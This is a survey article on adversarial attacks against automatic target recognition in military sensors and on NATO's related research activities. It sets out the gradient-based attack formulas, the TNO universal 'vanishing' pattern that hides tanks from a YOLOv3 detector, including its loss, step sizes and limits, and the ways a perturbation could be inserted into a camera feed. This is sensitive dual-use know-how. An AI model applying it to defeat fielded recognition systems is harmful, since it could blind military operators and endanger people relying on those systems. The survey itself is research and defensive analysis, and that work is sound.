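# Adversarial robustness of automatic target recognition in NATO-sponsored research

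## How target recognition models work and how they can be fooled

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that detects objects of military interest in sensor data and assigns them to a class or type. The data can come from a camera, an infrared imager, a radar or a sonar, and the objects range from tanks to sea mines. Armed forces want ATR because operators are few and searching is tiring. One person may have to watch several video streams for a vehicle that may be small, distant or camouflaged.

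ATR increasingly uses deep neural networks, which learn to sort images from labelled examples instead of following rules an engineer wrote. These networks can be fooled by adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose to cause a wrong output. The network often gives that output with high confidence, even when a person would notice little or no change in the input. The adversarial robustness of an ATR system is its ability to keep giving correct outputs when an opponent supplies such inputs.

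NATO's Science and Technology Organization (STO) organises joint research by member nations, whose defence laboratories also run their own experiments. Much of that work is restricted or unpublished, while universities and technology companies have published most of the basic theory. Three labels therefore show where each result comes from: "NATO publication" for a publication from a NATO body, "allied national research" for work that an allied defence body did or funded, and "outside research" for everything else.

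### From the sensor to the operator

*Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf, 2024) is allied national research from the Dutch organisation TNO. It uses as test material a recording of a T-72 tank driving in a circle 1,500 metres from an infrared camera. The recording comes from the ATR Algorithm Development Image Database, a public set of videos of military and civilian vehicles.

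The camera delivers a frame, which is a grid of numbers. Software corrects bad pixels, steadies the picture and attaches other data from the platform, such as position, altitude, time and laser range. In the basic design described in *Definitions and Performance Measures*, the opening chapter of an ATR textbook, two components then process the frame. A prescreener marks every spot that stands out from its surroundings. A classifier takes the small image around each spot, rejects clutter (such as a hot patch of ground or a gap between two trees) and assigns a category to what remains. This division reduces the computation needed. In *An Overview of Automatic Target Recognition*, allied national research from Lincoln Laboratory in the United States, Dudgeon and Lacoss (1993) explain that algorithms that search separately for each target type tend to need prohibitive amounts of processing, so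 an early detection stage discards most of the data.

Newer detectors do both jobs in one network. YOLOv3, which van Lier and colleagues trained and then attacked, turns a frame into a list of boxes. Each box has a position, a width and a height, an objectness score between 0 and 1 (the probability that the box holds any object) and a class probability.

An engineer sets a score threshold, and only detections above it enter the target report. The report gives at least each detection's location in the image and on a map, its assigned categories and their probabilities. A lower threshold finds more targets but raises more false alarms. The threshold also makes an attacker's work easier, because the attacker can hide the T-72 by pushing its score from just above the threshold to just below it, without making the network output "bush".

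The report then reaches an operator, often as boxes drawn over the video. *Definitions and Performance Measures* counts most ATR as aided recognition in the broad sense that the software reduces the workload and a person stays involved in the decision. That person is a safeguard, but perhaps a weaker one than it appears, because the software and the operator generally receive the data along different paths. The ATR might process 14-bit pixels at 120 frames per second while the operator watches 8-bit video at 30. An alteration inserted only into the ATR's path would not appear on the operator's screen. If the two share a path, the attacker has to hide the change from the operator, which van Lier and colleagues made a requirement of their attack.

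Detection establishes that a target is present, recognition establishes its class, such as a tank rather than a truck, and identification establishes its model, such as a T-72 rather than an M1. The boundaries between these terms vary from one programme to the next. Dudgeon and Lacoss call the line between detection and recognition ill defined, and the textbook chapter mentions a programme in which "identifying" a person on foot meant establishing that he carried a large weapon and not a farm tool. A related NATO agreement, STANAG 4347, standardises the nominal range of thermal imagers. According to *Infrared detection, recognition and identification of handheld objects* (2012), its standard target is a main battle tank seen from the front.

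The severity of an attack depends partly on whether it defeats detection or only identification. Attacks can make objects vanish from the model's output, fabricate objects, shift the bounding boxes or change the labels. If an object vanishes, detection fails and so does every later step. If the model labels a T-72 as another type of tank, only identification fails, which may matter very little to an operator who just needs to know that armour is approaching.

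### What the model receives

Electro-optical and infrared (EO/IR) data come from cameras that work in visible or infrared light. A frame is an array of brightness values, with one per pixel in a grey-scale or thermal image and three per pixel in a colour image. Visible-light cameras record mostly reflected light, so paint and shadow affect the image. A thermal image depends largely on temperature. Parts of a tank may be much hotter or colder than the ground, while much of the vehicle may match the background and disappear into it. Exhaust can blur the outline further by heating the ground beside the vehicle. A painted pattern that stands out in daylight may barely show in infrared.

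Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines echoes received along a flight path into an image. Each sample is a complex number that holds the strength and phase of the echo. An operator usually views only the strength, but the ATR may use both. A vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points on a dark, grainy background. The points come from scatterers, the parts of the vehicle that return a strong echo, and a modest change in viewing angle can rearrange the points. The rest of the image holds little information. *SRAW-Attack* (2026), a SAR study from outside the NATO-sponsored research, argues that this sparsity makes attacks harder, because an effective alteration often has to be stronger and more visible than it would be in a photograph.

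An imaging sonar sends out pulses of sound under water and builds a picture from the complex-valued echoes, much as a radar does with radio waves. A mine on the seabed typically shows as a bright echo with a dark acoustic shadow behind it, and the shape of the shadow can be as informative as the echo. A passive sonar only listens, producing a long one-dimensional recording that software commonly converts into a spectrogram, a picture of how loud each frequency is at each moment. Engines and propellers leave lines in the spectrogram, but a model for passive sonar has nothing like the outline of a ship to work from.

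### The formal definition

The mathematics of adversarial examples comes from outside research and applies to all these kinds of data. Let x be the input, y its correct label and θ the model's parameters. The loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that is small when the model gives the correct label a high probability and large when it does not. Training adjusts θ to make the loss small. An attacker leaves θ alone and adjusts the input:

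find δ that maximises L(θ, x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here δ is the perturbation, the change made to the input, and ε is the limit on its size. Size is usually measured by the maximum norm, ‖δ‖∞, the largest change to any single pixel. Van Lier and colleagues set ε at 8/255, so no pixel changed by more than 8 of the 255 steps between black and white. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) point out in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* that maximising the loss does not always make the model misclassify the altered image.

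The limit can take other forms. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) defines it as a set S of allowed perturbations, which represents what the attacker is able to do. An adversarial patch is a visible pattern that the attacker computes against a model and places on or near an object. Pixels inside the patch may change by any amount, but those outside it may not change. A model that withstands small changes across the whole image may still fail against a large change in one corner.

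An attacker can also aim for a particular wrong output. The attacker then replaces y with the desired label and minimises the loss instead of maximising it. In a vanishing attack on a detector, the desired output is an empty list of boxes, and the attacker looks for the smallest change that produces it.

### Why small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, start with a simple classifier that multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the image has 10,000 pixels (100 by 100), each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. A positive total means "tank" and a negative total means "no tank". The attacker may change each pixel by at most ε = 0.01, about two and a half grey levels on the 8-bit scale.

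To hide the tank, the attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by 0.01. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, which is nothing much. But all 10,000 changes push the same way:

0.01 × 10,000 × 0.01 = 1.0.

An image that scored +0.5 now scores −0.5, so the output no longer includes the tank. In general, the shift is ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels. With ε at the Dutch experiment's limit of 8/255, the shift would be about 3.1.

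Random noise of the same strength has far less effect, because its signs match those of the weights only about half the time and the contributions mostly cancel. If every pixel moves up or down by 0.01 at random, the typical shift is √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01, a hundredth of what the attacker achieves. A model's tolerance of sensor noise is therefore poor evidence that it will tolerate an attack. Van Lier and colleagues compared their pattern with uniform noise under the same limit and with a copy of the pattern whose pixels had been shuffled.

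The shift grows with the number of pixels only if the weights stay the same size. An image with 40,000 pixels and weights of 0.0025 gives the same shift of 1.0, so high resolution does not by itself make a model easier to fool.

The effect is easy to produce in practice. Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error rate of a linear classifier for handwritten threes and sevens from 1.6% to 99%. They used ε = 0.25, a quarter of the brightness range. The change is plainly visible, but a person can still read the digits.

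### One step and many steps

A deep network is not a weighted sum, but close to a given image a weighted sum can approximate it. The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the loss rises as the pixel gets brighter, and it takes over the role of the weights. This yields the fast gradient sign method:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, so every pixel moves by the full allowance in whichever direction raises the loss. Computing the gradient takes one backward pass through the network, as in training. With ε = 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues made a neural network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those errors. This is a problem for ATR because a threshold that removes low-confidence detections would not remove errors like these.

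Researchers dispute whether near-linearity causes the weakness. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as the generally accepted one at the time. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested its main assumption. If the explanation held, a clean image and its altered version would lie in the same linear region of the network. They lay in different regions, and the network was less linear along the direction of the attack than along random directions. The linear explanation is therefore incomplete at best, even though the method works.

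If the loss surface bends, one long step along the initial slope can miss the worst point. The iterated form takes short steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))].

Here α is the step size, and Π keeps each pixel within ε of its original value. Kurakin and colleagues used steps of one grey level, taking ten steps when ε was 8 and twenty when it was 16. They compared the methods on 50,000 photographs. The one-step method halved the classifier's accuracy when ε was 2 grey levels, the smallest value they tried, and raising ε as far as 32 reduced accuracy almost no further. The iterated method made finer changes and fooled the classifier more often when ε was below 48.

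Mądry and colleagues ran the iterated attack, which they call projected gradient descent, from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjecture that no attack using only gradients will do much better, though they concede that isolated points with higher loss could exist. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes the method as the standard benchmark attack. The Dutch attack on the tank detector belongs to the same family, but it trains a single pattern on many frames so that the attacker can reuse it on frames it was never trained on.

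### What the attacker knows and where the attack enters

Calculating the gradient used in all these formulas requires the model's parameters. An attack by someone who has them is called a white-box attack. Van Lier and colleagues write that an attacker could get the parameters through an insider in a partner project, interception during distributed training, theft over a network, or reverse engineering of captured hardware. The textbook chapter mentions that an ATR can accept a command to make itself useless when captured. Van Lier and colleagues judge that a successful white-box attack on a well-protected military system is generally unlikely but could have severe consequences.

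In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge of the model, such as the type of network but not its parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows nothing of its inner workings. One black-box method is to send the model many inputs and study the outputs, which is hard to imagine doing with an enemy's fielded equipment. The other relies on transfer, which occurs when an attack computed against one model also works on another. The attacker trains a substitute model, computes an attack against it, and uses the result on the real system. Alhajjar's essay *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) comes from the Joint Air Power Competence Centre in Germany, so it is a NATO publication in the broad sense. It presents transfer as a way to approximate a white-box attack.

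Attacks computed on an approximation of the target model usually succeed less often than attacks computed on the target itself. Goodfellow and colleagues' network misclassified 89.4% of digits altered to fool it, but only 40.9% of digits altered to fool a second network. Mądry and colleagues report that a model for small colour photographs, hardened by training on adversarial examples, kept 46% accuracy under their strongest white-box attacks and 64% under transferred ones. An exception is the second network in the digit experiment, which had been hardened in a similar way. It misclassified slightly more transferred examples (19.6%) than examples computed against it directly (17.9%), which suggests that the direct one-step attack had not found the most effective alterations.

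Attacks also differ in where they enter the system, regardless of how much the attacker knows. A digital attack alters the data after the sensor has recorded it. The attacker controls every pixel but needs access to the camera hardware or its output stream, perhaps through a software update, a supplier or a maintenance visit. A physical attack alters the scene or the received signal, so that the sensor records the deceptive input. The attacker needs no access to the system but cannot control the recorded data exactly, because distance, angle, light and sensor noise also affect it.

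How much of an attack's effect survives printing and photographing depends on how the attack was prepared. Kurakin and colleagues printed altered images, photographed the sheets with a phone and found that a large fraction still fooled the classifier, even though the alterations had not been adapted to the camera. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) reported the opposite for unadapted perturbations of up to 16 grey levels, which printing destroyed. When the attack instead computed its loss from the model's output on the photographed print, the model's accuracy fell to zero in many cases. That test used only six images, so it does little to overturn the earlier finding. Both studies used sheets of paper in front of a phone, and those conditions are very different from recognising a tank at 1,500 metres.

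Knowledge and point of entry together give a grid on which the main kinds of attack have a place.

| | White-box | Grey-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | Perturbation from the model's own gradients, added to the data stream | Perturbation from a model of the same type with other parameters | Perturbation transferred from a substitute or found through queries |
| Physical | Patch or camouflage pattern computed against the actual model | Pattern computed against a model of the same type | Pattern transferred from a substitute; decoys; false echoes |

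Perturbation, in the narrow sense of faint changes to pixels, belongs in the digital row. Adversarial camouflage belongs in the physical row, and its column depends on the model the designer had available. Spoofing, the creation of signals that imitate a target, belongs mostly at the lower right, because someone who transmits false radar echoes needs to know the radar's frequency and timing but not the network's weights. The columns describe only knowledge of the model, so a "black-box" spoofer may know a great deal about the sensor.

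### Ordinary failure and classical camouflage

ATR can also fail without an attack. Fog, clutter, a damaged vehicle or a vehicle type missing from the training data can cause a miss or a false alarm. *Definitions and Performance Measures* classifies these factors as operating conditions and warns that a measured detection rate predicts future performance only to the extent that future data resemble the test data.

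In an adversarial attack, unlike in bad weather, an opponent searches for the inputs that the model handles worst. In the notation above, ordinary testing averages L(θ, x, y) over the test data, whereas adversarial testing averages the largest L(θ, x + δ, y) that any allowed δ can produce. Good results in fog are therefore little evidence of good results under attack. Alhajjar adds that worst-case inputs might be rare in everyday life, but that military opponents have the time and ability to construct them and often control the ground on which the system operates.

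A single missed tank is not enough to show which kind of failure occurred. Testers must compare the result with one for the same vehicle without the pattern, or with random noise of equal strength. Some test objects fall between the two kinds. For example, a confuser is a target-like object that a test team deliberately inserts to see whether the ATR rejects it, but the team does not need to compute it against a model.

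*Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, a legal article on countermeasures against military AI, observes that the basic intent behind adversarial methods is not new in warfare. Classical camouflage is also deliberate, but it makes a vehicle resemble its background to the human eye. Designers of adversarial patterns instead work from a model's gradients or outputs. The resulting pattern may look garish to a person and may lose its effect once the defender changes the model.

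The two overlap in practice because painted camouflage also makes it harder for software to separate a vehicle from its surroundings. Test rules can conceal this effect. According to *Definitions and Performance Measures*, the reference data for a trial may allow an ATR to miss a target under camouflage netting without penalty, in which case a net that hides a tank from the software does not lower the measured detection rate.

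## What NATO sponsors and what it has published

When NATO sponsors research, it usually organises the work and the nations pay for it. Most of the STO's portfolio belongs to the Collaborative Programme of Work, a set of joint activities for scientists from government laboratories, armed forces, universities and companies. NATO STO's *CPoW 2024* (2024), the programme's public edition, counts roughly 5,000 people in the network and 343 activities under way on 1 January 2024. The nations finance these people directly. The Czech military research institute Vojenský technický ústav lists newly proposed activities in *Návrhy nových aktivit Organizace pro vědu a technologie NATO podzim 2024* (2024), which says that joining is free, but that the STO does not give grants and that NATO, with rare exceptions, does not cover participants' costs.

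As a partial exception, the Chief Scientist opened a grants programme in October 2024 for studies of emerging topics and for work that raises awareness of science, according to NATO STO's annual *2024 Highlights*. The Chief Scientist's office also has its own budget for advice to NATO.

The Centre for Maritime Research and Experimentation (CMRE) in La Spezia, Italy, is the STO's own laboratory, with its own staff, and its customers pay for the research. Requests come from NATO's military headquarters, including Maritime Command and Allied Command Transformation, which also funds some of the centre's projects. CMRE's research is maritime, so it is relevant here for sonar and has little bearing on the recognition of tanks.

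An experiment done under an STO number is therefore normally a national experiment, with national staff and funding. The STO contributes meetings, comparison between countries and a place to publish.

### How an activity begins

Ideas can come from nations, individual scientists or NATO bodies, but at least four nations must support an activity before it starts. Its backers write a proposal, which one of the STO's scientific committees must endorse unanimously. The proposal then goes to the Science and Technology Board, where senior defence science officials from the nations have two weeks to object. If nobody does, the activity is approved. A single nation can presumably block a proposal at either stage.

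A committee that finds an idea immature can first set up an exploratory team to study whether a larger project is worthwhile. Trifiletti, in *NATO Leverages MITRE's AI Expertise*, describes these teams as one-year efforts that need only two nations. This seems to conflict with the four-nation rule, which NATO STO states for every activity. But exploratory teams do not normally need the board's full approval, so a lower requirement for them would make sense.

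The main working format is the research task group, a team of national experts that has up to three years to solve a defined problem and may run field trials or demonstrations. Symposia and lecture series spread existing knowledge, and the STO issues a publication for each.

An activity's number begins with the abbreviation of the committee in charge, and "ET" in the middle marks an exploratory team. Research on fooling ATR overlaps with the work of three committees. Information Systems Technology (IST) handles artificial intelligence and cybersecurity. Systems Concepts and Integration (SCI) handles countermeasures and the survival of military platforms. Sensors and Electronics Technology (SET) handles sensors, and its radar remit explicitly includes target recognition.

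### How the labels of origin apply

Under this funding arrangement, one country may have paid for every experiment in a NATO publication, so the three labels of origin are less obvious than they look. A Dutch government scientist's experiment appears in a NATO publication if the paper is in the proceedings of an STO symposium, but an article on the same experiment in an ordinary journal is allied national research, even if an STO group discussed the work for two years beforehand.

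The labels do not indicate the quality of a work, and a NATO cover does not mean that the Alliance has adopted its conclusions.

### The activities that bear on the subject

Ten activities in the 2024 programme are closely related to the adversarial robustness of ATR, but none has a title that covers both adversarial robustness and ATR. IST-221's title mentions adversarial attacks, and SET-283's mentions ATR.

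In the table's last column, "not found" means that a search turned up no publication. "Not checked" means that the activity's outputs have not been searched, so a public report may well exist.

| Activity | Subject | Type | Start | Publications, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IST-ET-125 | Threats to coalition AI | Exploratory team | Before 2024, apparently March 2023 | Public description of the team; report not checked |
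| IST-210 | AI security and assurance for military systems | Symposium | Listed for 2024, held October 2025 | Proceedings not found; journal issue planned for autumn 2026, appearance not checked |
| IST-215 | AI assurance and security | Research task group | 2024 | Not checked |
| IST-221 | Defence against adversarial attacks on machine learning | Research task group | 2024 | Not found |
| SCI-325 | Camouflage and deception in land field trials | Research task group | Before 2024 | Not checked |
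| SCI-359 | Camouflage, concealment and deception against AI | Research task group | Before 2024 | Not checked |
| SCI-ET-064 | Multispectral decoys for land warfare | Exploratory team | 2024 | Not checked |
| SET-283 | Machine-learning ATR on radar images | Research task group | Before 2024 | Not checked |
| SET-330 | Algorithms as observers of sensor images | Research task group | Before 2024 | Not checked |
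| SET-336 | AI for military situational awareness | Lecture series | 2024 | Not checked |

A programme entry shows that the STO approved an activity, but not what the activity found. Activities listed under "starting in 2024" may not have begun that year. IST-210 is on that list, and its participants met in October 2025.

IST-221 has the title closest to the subject. A search by number and by title found no report, no list of member nations and no paper by a member that mentions the group. A task group that started during 2024 has until some point in 2027 to finish, so a group on schedule would be expected to have no public record in late 2026. The same would be expected of a group whose results are restricted or one that never began work, and an outsider cannot tell which of these is the case.

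The four older groups, SCI-325, SCI-359, SET-283 and SET-330, all existed before 2024, so under the three-year limit their work should be over by the end of 2026. Some may have finished much earlier, since the programme counts activities that are only awaiting publication as ongoing. Any open reports from these groups should be on the NATO STO website, where it posts its publicly releasable scientific publications.

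The programme does not name the nations in each group either. The four-nation rule gives a minimum, and nothing more.

The choice of ten is also a judgement. The same programme lists SCI-327, on countermeasures against the imaging seekers of anti-aircraft missiles, and SCI-332, on electronic attack against modern radar. Both concern deceiving sensors, and either group could have tested recognition software, though neither title indicates that it did.

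### From hybrid operations to adversarial attacks

NATO's interest in attacks on AI grew out of much broader work. In 2021 the STO held IST-190, a symposium on hybrid military operations. Its *NATO Chief Scientist Report* (2022) reviewed the organisation's AI research, from intelligence work to networked platforms, and called AI the emerging technology that drew the most interest in both defence and civilian life. Alhajjar's essay for the Joint Air Power Competence Centre gave a practical reason to worry about attacks on AI: armed forces had already put computer vision into service in Iraq and Syria to detect people and objects of interest.

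The first step specific to security was an exploratory team on threats to coalition AI, led by Christina Liaghati and Keith Manville of MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the US government. The team was probably IST-ET-125, whose title matches Trifiletti's description for MITRE almost word for word, though she does not give the team's number. It began work in Paris in March, apparently of 2023, alongside a sister team on the adoption of AI. Together, the proposals for the two teams drew support from more than ten countries and NATO bodies.

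The team started from ATLAS, MITRE's public catalogue of the tactics that attackers use against AI systems. The team aimed to share protected information about threats and vulnerabilities, improve defences, and develop red-teaming, in which a friendly team attacks a system to find its weak points. Liaghati argued that ordinary cybersecurity reduces these risks much less than people assume. All of this applies to ATR, but equally to a logistics planner or a chatbot, and Trifiletti's account mentions no experiment on target recognition.

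Trifiletti notes that successful exploratory teams can turn into three-year task groups. IST-215, on AI assurance and security, looks like the result. NATO STO does not state the connection, but the timing fits, and so does the parallel case: the sister team on adoption has an equally obvious successor in IST-214, "Enabling AI Adoption for Enhanced Defense Interoperability", which also started in 2024. If that is right, IST-215 inherited a broad remit covering trust in AI systems as well as attacks on them. IST-221 is narrower, and its appearance in the same year suggests that the IST committee thought adversarial attacks needed a group of their own. (It may also mean only that a different set of nations proposed it.)

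### The IST-210 symposium

The most substantial public record of this work comes from IST-210, the symposium on AI security and assurance for military systems in McLean, Virginia. Authors submitted 60 abstracts, the organisers accepted 30 for a paper or a presentation, and 23 full papers followed, each with at least two independent technical reviews. These figures come from CTC (2025), an American contractor whose employee won the best paper prize.

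The winning paper, by Dave Saranchak, concerned model inversion, an attack in which someone with access to a trained model tries to reconstruct its training data. Saranchak's tool measures how much information a model leaks about that data, and its applications include military image classification. This matters to ATR developers because their training images may be secret. Unlike an attack using adversarial examples, model inversion does not impair the model's ability to recognise targets.

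A search for the proceedings found nothing, so it is unclear how many of the other papers dealt with fooling a recognition system. The nearest thing to a table of contents is the call for papers for *AISAMS26*, a NATO S&T Journal issue drawn from the symposium. It lists ten topics, including "Adversarial AI; robust and resilient AI" and the assessment of risks and vulnerabilities. Others include standards and metrics, certification, disinformation, frontier models, interoperability between allied systems, and legal and ethical questions. Target recognition is not listed, and the symposium was not organised around it, though a paper on it could fit under several of the topics.

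The journal issue should make part of the record public, as the journal is open access and authors had to obtain clearance for public release from their national authorities or institutions. The editors come from the US Naval Research Laboratory, Lancaster University, Defence Research and Development Canada, the Dutch organisation TNO and an American consultancy. They asked selected authors for versions of around 20 pages with significant revisions, such as new experiments or robustness assessments. The timetable on the NATO S&T Journal website set 26 June 2026 for final manuscripts and autumn 2026 for publication.

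Submission is by invitation only, and a national authority can refuse to clear a paper that describes a weakness in equipment still in use. A laboratory that found its tank detector easy to fool would have more trouble publishing than one that tested a method on public photographs. When the issue comes out, its papers may therefore lean towards generic methods and civilian data, whatever the full set of 23 contained.

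### What stays closed

The STO gives each activity one of five security marks, which the Czech lists reproduce: NATO Public Release, NATO Unclassified, NATO Restricted, NATO Confidential and NATO Secret. The last three require a security clearance. The autumn 2024 list from Vojenský technický ústav includes titles even for secret activities, but only organisations with the right clearance can get further details. A year earlier, the institute's *Návrhy nových aktivit Organizace pro vědu a technologie NATO podzim 2023* (2023) left out every proposal marked Restricted or higher.

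The 2024 list gives some idea of how much is closed. Of its 119 different activities, 16 are Restricted or Secret, 89 are Unclassified and 14 are marked for public release. SCI and SET, the two committees that deal with sensors and countermeasures, are much more closed. Ten of their 30 activities require a clearance, and none is marked for public release. For instance, SCI-367 models engagements that involve optical, infrared and radio-frequency sensors at once, conditions close to those an ATR system would face in combat. It is NATO Secret, and an outsider can learn its title and its planned start in January 2025.

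These figures describe one batch of proposals, which includes none of the ten activities in the table above. An activity's marking also does not necessarily apply to every document it produces, since an Unclassified group can release a report to the public if its members agree. Still, research on camouflage or decoys that defeat recognition software falls under the committees where closed activities are most common. NATO STO describes its 2024 programme as the publicly releasable portion, so it may omit other groups working on the subject.

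The IST committee seems to have changed its name. *Návrhy nových aktivit Organizace pro vědu a technologie NATO Jaro 2026* (2026), a spring 2026 list from the Czech defence industry association AOBP, includes an activity numbered IST-253 under a committee called C5I. A search for "Information Systems Technology" may therefore miss whatever IST-215 and IST-221 publish at the end of their terms.

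## Computed perturbations of camera and infrared images

Some defence laboratories publish their attacks in full, especially when they use public recordings. The TNO study by van Lier and colleagues is the clearest example for cameras, giving the data, equations and results of a digital attack on a detector of military vehicles. The attack was very effective against the detector the researchers computed it for, but mostly failed when they moved it to another camera.

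### Why a detector is a different target

A simple classifier gives one label for a whole image, so an attack on it has one output to change. A detector first proposes many boxes. *TOG* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020), outside research from Georgia Tech that supplied TNO's method, describes this process in YOLOv3. The network divides the frame into grids of several resolutions, and each grid cell proposes several boxes. The software multiplies each box's objectness score by its highest class probability and discards the box if the result is below the threshold. Where the remaining boxes overlap heavily, it keeps the best one.

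To hide a tank, an attacker has to suppress every candidate box that covers it, or the detector will report the next-best box instead. The attacker can do this by lowering the boxes' objectness scores, without changing the class probabilities. If a box's objectness falls to 0.02, its final score cannot exceed 0.02, even if the network still gives "tank" a probability of 0.99.

The loss used to train YOLOv3 has parts for objectness, box position and class. In a vanishing attack, the attacker sets the desired output to an empty list. The position and class parts count only boxes that should contain an object, so they drop out and leave

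L(x, ∅) = λ · Σᵢ −ln(1 − Cᵢ).

Here Cᵢ is the objectness score of candidate i and λ is a fixed weight. A candidate on the tank with a score of 0.95 adds 3.0 to the sum, while one on bare grass with a score of 0.01 adds only 0.01. An attack that reduces the sum therefore acts mainly on candidates with high scores.

The same loss can serve other aims. In a fabrication attack, Chow and colleagues increase the loss for the detector's original list of objects, which fills the image with false boxes. In a mislabelling attack, they keep the boxes but substitute wrong labels, such as "umbrella" for a stop sign. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020) later uses only the objectness part of the loss for vanishing and fabrication, and only the class part for mislabelling.

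Chow and colleagues tested these attacks on everyday photographs, limiting brightness changes to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8/255. They measured mean average precision (mAP), a score that falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones. The mAP of one version of YOLOv3 fell from 83% to 0.3% under the vanishing attack, to 1.4% under the fabrication attack, and to 1.7% under a mislabelling attack that gave each object the label the network considered least likely.

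### How TNO computed one pattern for many frames

Those attacks compute a new perturbation for every image. On a desktop computer, Chow and colleagues needed 0.37 seconds for each vanishing attack on a smaller YOLOv3 model. A camera running at 30 frames per second captures 11 frames in that time. They therefore also computed a universal perturbation, a single pattern that works on many images. It took eight hours to prepare but only about a thousandth of a second to add to an image. It was less effective than individual perturbations, reducing the larger YOLOv3 model's mAP to 14% rather than 0.3%.

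Van Lier and colleagues built a universal vanishing attack for military video. They call the pattern a patch, though it faintly covers the whole frame. Their data show seven military vehicles, a pickup truck and an SUV, each driving in a circle 100 metres across. They used recordings from eight distances between 1,000 and 4,500 metres, made in visible light by day and in mid-wave infrared by day and by night.

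They started with a YOLOv3 network that already recognised everyday objects and trained it further on the vehicle recordings. They then fixed the network's parameters and filled a pattern n with random values inside the permitted limit. At each step they added the pattern to training frames, calculated the loss for an empty list and adjusted the pattern to reduce that loss:

nₜ₊₁ = Π[nₜ − α · sign(∂L(xₜ + nₜ, ∅)/∂nₜ)].

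This is the iterated gradient method with a minus sign, because the attack minimises the loss. Here xₜ is the training frame at step t. The step size α was 0.0001, about a fortieth of one grey level, so no single frame could change the pattern much. Changes that helped on most frames would accumulate, and those that helped on only a few would tend to cancel out. The researchers also flipped, shifted and resized the frames at random during training so that the pattern would not depend on a vehicle's position or apparent size.

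To choose the limit, they trained patterns of different strengths on daytime infrared video. Without a pattern the detector's mAP was 0.59. It fell to 0.39 at a limit of 4/255, to 0.16 at 6/255 and to 0.03 at 8/255. From 9/255 upwards the pattern became easier to see, so they settled on 8/255.

mAP can fall even when the detector finds as many vehicles as before. The weakest pattern, at 4/255, cut mAP by a third, but the detector still found 72% of the vehicles, compared with 70% without any pattern. The results also did not change smoothly with strength. The detector found 14% of the vehicles at 5/255 but 37% at the supposedly stronger 6/255, so chance in the training of each pattern probably plays a part.

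### What the pattern did to the detector

To test the effect of distance, the researchers trained a pattern only on vehicles at 1,500 metres and applied it at the seven other distances. Average mAP in daytime infrared fell from 0.55 to 0.07. The reductions averaged 89% and ranged from 78% at 2,500 metres to 100% at 4,500 metres. The 100% figure means little, because the detector's mAP at that distance was only 0.10 before the attack. The abstract gives a median reduction above 95% for this test, but the median of the results by distance is about 90%.

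The two controls suggest that the arrangement of the pattern was responsible. Uniform noise reduced mAP by less than 1%, and a shuffled copy of the pattern reduced it by 16%, far less than the original did.

In the test of vehicle type, they trained a pattern on a BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle and the SUV, then applied it to the seven other vehicles. In daytime infrared, the average mAP fell from 0.62 to 0.02. The attack was less effective in visible light, where the average fell from 0.70 to 0.19 and the BTR-70 personnel carrier still had an mAP of 0.41, down from 0.92.

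These are strong results for a pattern made from so little data, but the test conditions were favourable. All the vehicles drove the same circle in front of the same cameras, and the recordings contain no rain or haze. Van Lier and colleagues say they do not know how well the attack would work on newer detectors, or on detectors that combine several frames to find small objects. The attack would not work on systems that detect movement without deep learning.

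The researchers accept that trained operators might notice the pattern. They judged its visibility themselves and describe no trial with operators. The pattern also adds fine detail that a camera lens would normally blur, which could make compressed files larger or show up in a frequency analysis of the image. If a detector normally reports people and civilian cars as well, an empty screen could itself look suspicious.

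### Moving the pattern to another camera

The researchers trained a separate YOLOv3 detector for each kind of imagery and then tried each pattern against the other two detectors on their own imagery. The table gives the average reduction in mAP.

| Pattern trained on | Infrared, day | Infrared, night | Visible light, day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared, day | 97% | 39% | 29% |
| Infrared, night | 42% | 87% | 18% |
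| Visible light, day | 7% | 2% | 75% |

Van Lier and colleagues conclude that the attack no longer succeeds when the camera changes. This is fair for the visible-light pattern, but a reduction of around 40% between day and night infrared is still a serious loss for a detector, although most of the effect has gone.

The experiment cannot show why the patterns transferred badly, because both the imagery and the network's parameters changed each time. A test against a second detector trained on the same camera's video would separate the two causes. It would also better represent an enemy who knows which sensor a vehicle carries but does not have its detection software.

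### The access a digital attack needs

The attacker has to break in twice, first to obtain the model's parameters and then to reach the images on their way to the model. From the second break-in on, the attacker no longer needs the parameters, which is why Chow and colleagues call their universal attack "black-box". But they used the detector's gradients to prepare it, so TNO's term, "white-box", describes the whole operation better.

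An attacker could add a computed perturbation at the camera, on the link between camera and computer, or in stored imagery that software will search later. In *A Human-in-the-Middle Attack against Object Detection Systems*, a University of Exeter study from outside the NATO-sponsored research, Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2022) used a hardware device to add a universal perturbation between a USB camera and a detector. This shows that real-time insertion is possible, but a USB camera is a much easier target than a military video system with encryption and physical protection. With stored imagery, an attacker has more time and could compute a separate, more effective perturbation for each image.

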